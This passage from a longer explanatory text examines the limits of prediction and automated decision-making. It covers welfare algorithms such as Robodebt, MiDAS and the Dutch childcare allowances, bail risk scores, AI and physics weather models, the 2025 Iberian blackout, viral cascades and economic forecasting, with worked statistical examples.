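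When a decision can wait or be revised, people can use feedback instead of long-range prediction. A school that checks Bella's marks every term can notice within months that something is wrong, without having predicted it six years earlier.

### Using weak predictions to allocate help

A low R² doesn't make a prediction useless, because choosing whom to help requires only a ranking that is better than chance. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, tested this on German employment records. Their model predicted how long new jobseekers would stay unemployed, with an R² of just 0.15. About 15% were still out of work after a year. If an employment office uses the model to decide whom to screen for extra support, the results for every 1,000 jobseekers would be roughly these:

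| Jobseekers screened | Long-term unemployed found with the model | Found by choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 15 |
| 250 | 84 | 38 |

The model more than doubles the number of long-term unemployed people found. But it predicts poorly for any one person, since 166 of the 250 people it flags would have found work within a year anyway. To find three-quarters of the long-term unemployed, the office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers.

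A prediction with an R² of 0.03, the median for the American teenagers, is much less useful but still has some value. In the bell-curve model that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use for their theory, screening a quarter of the population with such a prediction would find about 34% of the worst-off 15%, compared with 25% by chance. For the 31% of outcomes where the models did no better than predicting the average, there is no reason to expect any gain.

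Weak predictions do better than their R² suggests because the benefit of ranking grows with its square root. Suppose the benefit people get from some form of help follows a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the setting studied by Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*. The predicted benefits then have a standard deviation of *σ*√R². The top tenth of a bell curve lies on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so giving help to the tenth with the highest predictions yields

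average benefit = *μ* + 1.75*σ*√R².

Choosing at random yields *μ*, and choosing with perfect predictions yields *μ* + 1.75*σ*. Predictions with an R² of 0.15 therefore achieve 39% of the possible gain from ranking, and those with an R² of 0.03 achieve 17%.

Money may be better spent on screening more people than on improving the prediction. In the German data, screening another 10% of jobseekers generally found more of the long-term unemployed than raising R² by 0.1 would have. A decision tree with four levels, which fits on a sheet of paper, found only 1% to 8% fewer than the full model. An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people.

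All this assumes that a mistake does little harm. A jobseeker who gets an unnecessary interview loses an hour, but a defendant jailed before trial because of a wrong forecast may lose a job or a home. Perdomo limits his results to assistance that benefits most recipients.

His model also ranks people by how much they would gain, whereas the German one ranks them by how long they are likely to be out of work. The two rankings can differ because someone facing years of unemployment due to a serious illness may gain less from a training course than someone at moderate risk who lacks one qualification. To learn who gains most, an employment office would have to compare similar jobseekers with and without the course.

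## Applying one decision rule to many people

An employment office can rank every jobseeker cheaply and consistently with a single formula. But if the formula is wrong about a certain kind of person, it is wrong about everyone of that kind at once, just as a design flaw affects every aircraft of the same model.

### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest, an American judge decides, often within minutes, whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict who would fail to appear in court, then simulated jailing people in order of predicted risk. The program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. *Man and machine*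 (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, explains that "crime" here mostly means missing a court date.

The gain comes from ranking defendants by risk more accurately. According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), judges give too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's prior record. They release some defendants who are so risky that jailing one of them would allow the release of several low-risk defendants without increasing missed court dates. A model trained only to imitate the judges also outperformed them, as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they imitated.

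Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so the researchers compared only released defendants, whose outcomes are known. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The two judges see similar defendants because cases are assigned more or less at random. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the program's 80 missed court, the program chose better than the strict judge.

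The headline figures do require guesses, because the simulation also releases people whom the judges jailed. The researchers assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If the judges noticed something in court that the records omit, this assumption favours the program. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in such outcomes relies on assumptions nobody can verify. The evidence that the program ranks defendants better than judges do is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages.

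Other risk scores have done less well. COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, was right about reoffending 65% of the time in a test by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. Volunteers recruited online were right 67% of the time, as Inverse's *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism* reports. The volunteers saw seven facts about each person, compared with 137 for COMPAS. But someone had already selected and summarized those seven facts, which doesn't happen in a busy courtroom. COMPAS added little to a few basic facts in this test, which didn't measure how well judges would have done.

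In a randomised trial in real hearings, judges received a score called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found little overall effect on their decisions in early data. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the score tended to be harsher than the judge when the two disagreed, and that on its own it wrongly predicted reoffending more often than the judges did. Albright (2024) found a larger influence in another setting, where lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant goes on to commit a violent crime. The gain in New York was simulated for one particular program, so a court that buys a different score cannot count on it.

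### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose 1,000 officials each decide 100 benefit claims a year and get 2% of them wrong. They misread different forms on different days, so their mistakes are independent. Over 100,000 claims, they make 2,000 errors on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44.

Even the worst year in fifty would typically bring only about 2,100 errors.

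A rule's errors can be distributed very differently across people and years and still give the same average error rate of 2%. The rule might be wrong every year about the same 2,000 people, such as those with irregular earnings. Or it might be right about everyone for 49 years and wrong about everyone in the fiftieth, after somebody loads a faulty file.

| | Average errors a year | Errors in the worst year of fifty | Average errors left after a second decision on each wrong claim |
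|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent officials | 2,000 | about 2,100 | 40 |
| Rule with a permanent blind spot | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rule that fails completely one year in fifty | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |

A second official has only a 2% chance of repeating the first one's mistake, but rerunning the same rule on the same data gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Most real systems lie between these extremes. If *n* is the number of decisions, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, then

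standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

With *ρ* = 0 this gives 44, as before. With *ρ* = 0.01 it gives about 1,400, and with *ρ* = 1 it gives 14,000. A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice in a handful of cases, but it makes the yearly total more than thirty times as variable as it would be with no correlation.

Officials also make correlated errors, because they have the same training and the same manual. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research by Dhami and Ayton in which a simple decision tree using only a few facts accurately modeled British bail decisions. Replacing officials with a rule increases a correlation that already exists.

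### Robodebt in Australia

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while tax records show earnings for a whole year. In 2015 the government began using tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. If this average was higher than the reported figure, the person had to prove that the report was right or repay the difference in benefits.

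A student might earn A$13,000 from July to December, then claim benefits from January to June and truthfully report no earnings. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is A$500 a fortnight, so the system infers A$500 of unreported earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense* explains that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

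Compliance officers used to investigate such discrepancies and contact the people involved, but Robodebt removed this check. The automated scheme aimed to open as many cases in a week as the department usually handled in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). By November 2019 the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*.

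People did appeal, and tribunal rulings against the debts pointed clearly to the fault. The department rejected the tribunal's reasoning and kept averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. It also did not take these cases to the tribunal's upper level, where the rulings would have become public. The manager of its appeals branch had not read a 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable. She told the Royal Commission that her staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

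The scheme ended after the government's senior lawyer advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the debts it had tried to collect.

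### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

Michigan also averaged earnings when it used a computer system called MiDAS to search unemployment claims for fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency spread wages evenly over a whole quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through appeared to be working while claiming benefits. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency gave this as the reason for 72% of the 6,872 findings it had overturned in one batch.

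The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so their involvement doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap. A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing, because most of those cleared had received money they were not entitled to. They had not intended to deceive anyone, but MiDAS had treated a discrepancy as evidence of intent.

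Appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time. When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases. Judging MiDAS by the number of successful appeals would have made the problem look small, even though the high share of appeals that succeeded showed that it was severe.

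### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. When it suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, it stopped the allowances of that organisation's customers as a group, sometimes before investigating any of them. It also used a model trained on past correct and incorrect claims to select suspicious applications. The Dutch data protection authority later found the model discriminatory because it used nationality. In both cases the faulty input was group membership, which officials took as a sign of individual guilt.

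The penalty made these mistakes ruinous. Suppose a parent received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of their own share of the childcare costs. Under the "all or nothing" approach, the tax office could set the allowance at zero and demand the full €10,000. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) traces the lack of a safeguard to 2004, when the government's legal advisers recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet declined, in effect because the tax office had to work mechanically and exceptions would interfere with that.

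Complaints reached the top of government but did not change the approach. Parents wrote to a minister in 2013 and 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but the official then responsible regarded it as an isolated case. The courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019, so parents who went to court strengthened the precedent against them. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected families from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

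### Faults of the rule and faults of the institution

Robodebt would still have produced false debts if honest and attentive officials had applied the same rule, because averaging gives wrong answers for anyone with uneven earnings. But such officials would probably have stopped it before it began. The department in charge of welfare policy had already advised that the proposed averaging was unlawful, and the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

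The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal. Another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. Faulty arithmetic determined who received a false debt, but this went on for more than four years because of the institution's conduct.

Automation played an even smaller part in the Dutch case. People manually checked the applications that the model selected and decided that a family should lose its whole allowance over a small error. A perfectly accurate model would have spared some parents the check, but it would not have changed that penalty.

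The rarity of fraud is a problem for any rule, however honest the institution. The Royal Commission heard that fraud in Australian welfare was minuscule, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Suppose 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud and a rule is wrong about 2% of people, honest or not:

fraudsters flagged: 1,000 × 0.98 = 980
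honest people flagged: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980.

The rule is 98% accurate, but two-thirds of the people it flags are innocent. An agency can use such a rule to choose which files to review, but not to decide who owes money.

### Auditing and repairing a rule

Defenders of automation reply, correctly, that a rule is easier to correct than a thousand officials. An auditor can run it on test cases, find the fault and fix it for everyone at once, whereas nobody can make every judge in New York give more weight to prior records. The audit need not be large. If an auditor had drawn 200 of Michigan's computer-only findings at random, about 170 would have been wrong. A random sample also includes people who never appeal.

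The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government open its rules to independent experts and consider a body to audit automated decisions. It also wanted the agencies to tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings, which would let appeals correct the rule as well as the individual case. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney considers the reforms better at protecting individuals but still untested against harm across a whole system.

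Australia has had another failure, this time because nobody updated the rule. In 2022 a new law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off jobseekers who had missed required activities. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the extra step was never added to the computer system. Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* reports that the system automatically cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found the cancellations unlawful. The responsible department had also failed to set up digital safeguards that the law had required for more than three years.

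The government has since set aside A$44 million, mostly for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation as it reinstated part of the system.

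An attempt to repair a mistake can also make the same error in many cases. The Dutch government has compensated 44,000 parents, many because they said the tax office had stopped their allowance without sending a letter. Officials warned that records of the letters existed, but their superiors blocked them from using the records. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites sources who say that at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims. At €30,000 or more each, those parents received at least €600 million. The finance ministry replied that it could not give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. But reassessing 400 randomly chosen files would be enough to estimate the share of parents who were not victims to within about 5 percentage points.

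## Weather, power grids and the spread of content online

Benefit claims don't affect one another, but the parts of the atmosphere, a power grid or a social network do, so a small disturbance in one place can change what happens far away. Size alone doesn't make these systems impossible to predict or control. Weather forecasts are useful for more than a week, and grids nearly always keep supply and demand in balance, but predicting whether a single post will succeed online remains largely guesswork.

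### How errors grow in a weather forecast

To forecast the weather from physics, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and estimates the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. It calculates how these will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new values. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) collects 800 million observations a day and feeds 60 million of them into its physics model, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

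Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the normal pressure pattern stays above 0.6. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that ECMWF's forecasts met this test up to about 10 days ahead in 2019, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier, a gain of about one day per decade.

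The starting values are always slightly wrong, and the errors grow. If an error doubles every *T* days, then an initial error *e* reaches a size *E* that makes the forecast useless after

*t* = *T* log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

If forecast errors double every *T* days, cutting the initial error to a tenth extends the forecast range by *T* log₂10, or about 3.3*T* days. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would add up to 5 days, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 1.5 days.

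By this formula, every further tenfold cut would add another 5 days, without limit. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed, with a simplified model of turbulence, that errors in small features can double faster than errors in large ones. This can put a limit on forecasts that finer measurements cannot remove, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In an invented example, an error takes 4 days to spread from features 1,000 km across to features 2,000 km across, 2 days from 500 km to 1,000 km, 1 day from 250 km to 500 km, and so on, halving each time. If forecasters knew everything about features larger than 250 km, the largest features would stay predictable for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 days. Perfect knowledge down to 1 km would add only ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is less than a day, and even finer measurements could not extend the forecast beyond 8 days.

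The limit for predicting the real atmosphere seems to be about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues ran ECMWF's model from starting conditions that differed by a tenth of the present uncertainty, and assumed the model was perfect. After 15 days, the runs that began on 24 December 2015 differed about as much as random samples of the weather for that time of year. One run predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe, which actually had a cold surge, and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were close to normal.

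*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges this limit. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, an AI weather model, until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. Ten-day errors fell by 86% on average, and a smaller set of forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. But the method requires data on the weather it is predicting, so the study shows that better starting conditions exist but doesn't show that anyone could find them in time. Some of the adjustment also seems to compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, errors fell by 21% at most.

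### AI weather models in daily use

ECMWF put its own AI model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics model. AIFS uses weather records going back to 1979 to learn how one state of the atmosphere follows another. It needs about a thousandth of the energy that the physics model needs to make a forecast, according to ECMWF (2025). In July, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather.

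ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that, for most variables, AIFS makes errors 5% to 15% smaller than the physics model does in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to one extra day of warning. AIFS also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better, but tends to underestimate their intensity. Forecasters still need the physics model for fine detail, because it works on a 9 km grid and AIFS on a 31 km one. The physics model had also just made its largest gain in skill in over a decade.

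The AI model, AIFS, also failed in a way that a physics model would not. Its forecasts showed blobs of rain far from any real weather system, according to ECMWF (2026). An upgrade to the physics model had changed the soil-moisture values that AIFS takes as input, and AIFS had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain. ECMWF corrected the inputs and retrained the model. Forecasters can check every forecast against the actual weather within days, so a fault like this is unlikely to last for years as Robodebt did.

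AI weather models may be accurate partly because they leave out fast, small motions in the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, trained to jump 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. The 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version's for only 2.0. Small errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version, but in the 1-hour version they grew almost as fast as in a physics model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a model trained on data without the fast, small motions learns their average effect on the large ones, but not how quickly errors in the small motions grow.

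Shorter steps also give errors more chances to build up, which could explain part of the difference. But the researchers found the same pattern in an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where they could control which data the models received. Models trained on complete data forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than models trained on coarse data.

If small errors grow too slowly in AI models, the long forecasts that Vonich and Hakim obtained are weak evidence about the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI models, and ask whether leaving out small motions is part of the reason.

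### Balancing a power grid

Unlike the weather, the power grid is under engineers' control. Europe has the largest interconnected grid in the world, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of its operators. Generators across the continental part turn in step, producing current that alternates 50 times a second. When demand exceeds supply, they all slow down slightly. A power station can therefore detect a shortage a thousand kilometres away by measuring the frequency of its own current.

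Grid operators divide control tasks by speed. When frequency falls, generators automatically raise their output within seconds, in proportion to the fall. Over the next few minutes, a central controller instructs selected power stations to replace the missing power and restore the frequency. Hours ahead, markets and schedules determine which stations will run, using forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. People in control rooms handle problems the automatic systems don't cover, such as an unfamiliar oscillation or a damaged line.

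Imagine a grid whose generators together add 15,000 megawatts (MW) for every hertz the frequency falls. If a 1,500 MW power station fails, the frequency settles at

50 − 1,500/15,000 = 49.9 hertz.

Like cruise control, the automatic response leaves this small error, which the central controller then removes. In a grid twice as large, with twice as many generators responding, the same failure would lower the frequency by only 0.05 hertz. In this case, more generators make the grid easier to control because each one helps to damp the disturbance.

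Voltage is harder to manage because it varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded power lines tend to raise it.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 a failure of voltage control cut off electricity across Spain and Portugal, which together have nearly 60 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30 that morning. Power and voltage later began to oscillate across the grid. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure, which damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage.

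Operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and reconnecting them was a manual job. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Then generators began to disconnect:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Loss of 355 MW of wind and solar power in Granada |
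| 12:33:16 | Loss of 727 MW of solar power in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Loss of 928 MW of wind and solar power across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three losses came to 2,010 MW, about 8% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Digital Substation gives for Spain. Grids can usually survive a loss of that size if the only problem is a shortage of power. But these generators had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. Protective devices then switched off other generators, which protected that equipment but increased the danger to the grid.

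Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its 400 kV lines, and generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, which left little margin for error, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Some disconnected before the voltage reached those levels. The first transformer tripped when the 400 kV grid was at only 417.9 kV, because its protection was responding to high voltage on the transformer's other side, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings didn't meet the requirements or suit the needs of the grid.

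Many wind and solar farms kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to rising voltage. Some conventional power stations also provided less voltage control than they should have. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the Spanish grid operator had already asked for rules that would require renewable generators to help control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

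The last automatic defence cut off customers as the frequency fell. This helps when power is short, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because removing demand tends to raise the voltage further. Only 24 seconds passed between the first loss and the separation from France, which was too short for people to do anything useful. Their chance to prevent the cascade was before it started, when they could have kept a wider margin or more reactors connected.

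The spinning mass of heavy generators provides inertia, which slows changes in frequency. According to the passages that UKERC quotes, the expert panel found that the Spanish and Portuguese grids would have fallen out of sync with the rest of Europe's even with much more inertia, although some commentators blamed a lack of it. The cascade caused no significant disturbance in the rest of the interconnected European system.

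The investigation took almost eleven months and left some questions unanswered. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some generators had disconnected, because their owners had no recordings of the fault. Some clocks were also too poorly synchronised to show which event came first. Although the physics of circuits is well understood, investigators also needed to know how thousands of devices had behaved.

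### A music market with eight histories

No known equations describe how people pass on songs or posts, so researchers have to learn from outcomes, and they normally see only one outcome for each song or post. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that produced several outcomes for the same songs. Its 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

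Some participants chose songs without seeing other people's choices. The researchers used a song's popularity in this group as a measure of its quality. They randomly assigned the other participants to eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs, similar visitors and no downloads at the start, so any difference in a song's success between worlds came from chance and copying. To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across all 28 pairs of worlds and averaged the differences.

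Copying made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would become popular. Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the page. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

A toy model shows how copying can turn early luck into lasting success. Two equally good songs, A and B, start with one download each. Every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener picks A with probability 1/2. A then has two of the three downloads, so the second listener picks it with probability 2/3:

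both pick A: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
both pick B: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
one picks each: 1/3.

Every possible split is equally likely, however many listeners there are. After 1,000 listeners, A is as likely to have 5% of the downloads as 50%. If each listener had chosen by tossing a coin, A's share would almost certainly be between 45% and 55%.

Real listeners also have their own tastes, which is why the best songs in the experiment usually did well. But a false popularity ranking can become true. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the ranking, and most songs moved towards their false positions.

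### The limits of predicting Twitter cascades

The experiment was small and artificial, and its designers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied posts on Twitter, now called X, on a much larger scale. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, they tried to predict how many times people would share a post containing a link, using only facts available before anyone had shared it. They collected 852 million of these posts, made by 51 million users in February 2015, then trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

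| Facts the model used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content, including how well the same link had done before | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | about 0.2 |
| All facts, including the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for posts with complete information | 0.48 |

Past success, measured as the average number of shares for the user's last 200 posts, predicted almost as well on its own as all the facts together. The measures of content were crude, relying on categories and word counts. A current language model can assess a post's content much better, so content might add more today, though how much more depends on the role of chance.

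To estimate that role, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades in an artificial network of 7 million users. Each user who received a post passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. If all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew exactly how infectious they were and which user had started each cascade could reach an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% between posts, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact infectiousness. This is probably because the most infectious posts produce large cascades that vary enormously in size.

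Real forecasters don't know how infectious a post is, which lowers their maximum accuracy further. The simulation is much simpler than Twitter, so its figures are rough. Still, it suggests that a good part of the prediction error on Twitter is due to chance, and that better models or data would not remove it.

### Predictable averages

In an earlier study of Twitter, by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues in 2011, predictions of the size of single cascades had an R² of only about 0.34. But when the researchers compared average predicted sizes with average actual sizes, R² was about 0.98.

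Both can be true because averaging removes most of the luck. Let the total variation in cascade size be 100, of which the forecasts account for 34 and leave 66. Now sort the posts into groups of 100 that share the same forecast, and average the actual sizes in each group. If the errors are independent, averaging divides their variance by 100, leaving 0.66. For the averages,

R² = 34 ÷ (34 + 0.66) = 0.98.

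The group size is invented, but any large group gives a similar result. An advertiser who pays for thousands of posts can therefore forecast the total response fairly well without knowing which posts will spread widely.

Shared errors, like those of a faulty benefits rule, don't average out. If the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because its posts concern the same news event, at least a tenth of the 66, or 6.6, remains however large the group is. R² for the averages therefore can't exceed 34 ÷ (34 + 6.6) = 0.84. The forecasts must also be right on average, and a change in how the platform ranks posts could make every forecast too high or every forecast too low.

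Weather forecasters use the same principle when they average many forecasts with slightly different starting points. The average loses the detail of any one day but keeps some skill up to about 23 days ahead, according to research that Vonich and Hakim cite.

### Laws, measurements and repeated trials

The number of parts explains little of the difference between the three systems. They differ more in what forecasters know and can measure, and in how often they can test themselves:

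| | Weather | Power grid | Online sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known laws | Physics of air, water and heat | Physics of circuits, but equipment settings vary | No reliable law of what people pass on |
| Measurement | 60 million observations a day in one model | Good on main lines, poor for many small generators | Detailed records of shares, but no direct measure of appeal |
| Repeated trials | New weather tests the forecasts every day | Small disturbances are common, large blackouts rare | Billions of posts, but each has only one history |

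Accurate physical laws can partly make up for a lack of trials, as they do for aircraft, but only if engineers know the settings of the grid's equipment. Before April 2025, no European blackout had started with a cascade of high voltage, so the Spanish operators could not have foreseen theirs from experience alone. Twitter has plenty of past cases, but researchers can use a billion posts to learn how far posts spread on average, not to predict how far the next one will spread.

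Whether a disturbance shrinks or grows also depends on how the parts of a system interact. In frequency control, generators that respond to a shared signal shrink a disturbance, but small errors in a weather forecast and small differences in early downloads can grow. When differences grow, new measurements help forecasters. Weather centres start new forecasts from new observations every day, and a film studio can predict total ticket sales much better after the opening weekend. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking". It lets the studio change its advertising while the film is showing, but it comes too late to help the studio choose which film to make.

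## Steering an economy

Economic policy is the best-documented attempt to control a whole society, because governments and central banks have published targets, forecasts and results for decades. It works as a feedback loop in which statisticians measure output, jobs and prices, economists forecast them, and officials respond by changing an interest rate, a tax or a budget. A central bank that raises interest rates may wait more than a year to see the effect on prices.

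### Late data and slow effects

Statistical agencies publish most figures weeks or months after the period they describe and often revise them later, so economists have to estimate even the present, which they call nowcasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), a review by a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, shows that this becomes harder in turbulent times. The bank's estimates of annual inflation one quarter ahead typically missed by 0.20 percentage points in 2015–19, but by 1.23 points from April 2021 to September 2023, even though three-quarters of the year being measured had already passed.

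The effects of a decision are slow too. A higher interest rate first discourages borrowing, then spending and hiring, and only later slows wages and prices. Economists often put the lag at about 18 months. In the simple model of an aircraft holding its altitude, the strength of the correction *k* has to stay below π/(2*τ*), where *τ* is the delay. For a delay of 1.5 years,

*k* < π/3 ≈ 1.05 per year.

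If inflation is 4 points above target, a correction of this strength pushes it down at 4.2 points a year, and inflation then swings above and below the target every six years without settling. Inflation avoids overshooting only if *k* is at most about 0.25 per year. The bank would then start by pushing inflation down at 1 point a year, and would need more than five years to remove nine-tenths of the excess.

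The model is very crude. It has one fixed delay, while real effects build up gradually and at varying speeds. It also assumes that nobody forecasts anything and that inflation never fades by itself. In the early 1980s, American inflation fell much faster than the cautious version of the model allows, though unemployment rose steeply. The model does explain why central banks depend on forecasts. A bank that knew where inflation would be in 18 months could act on that figure and would not be bound by the limit.

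### Forecasting recessions

Economists have rarely predicted recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared the average private forecast with what happened in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as any year in which output fell, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years.

| When economists made the forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms |
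|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

Forecasts made in April of the year before were correct in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. Someone who always predicted "no recession" would have been correct in 1,153. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better, predicting 6 of the 153 recessions at that stage.

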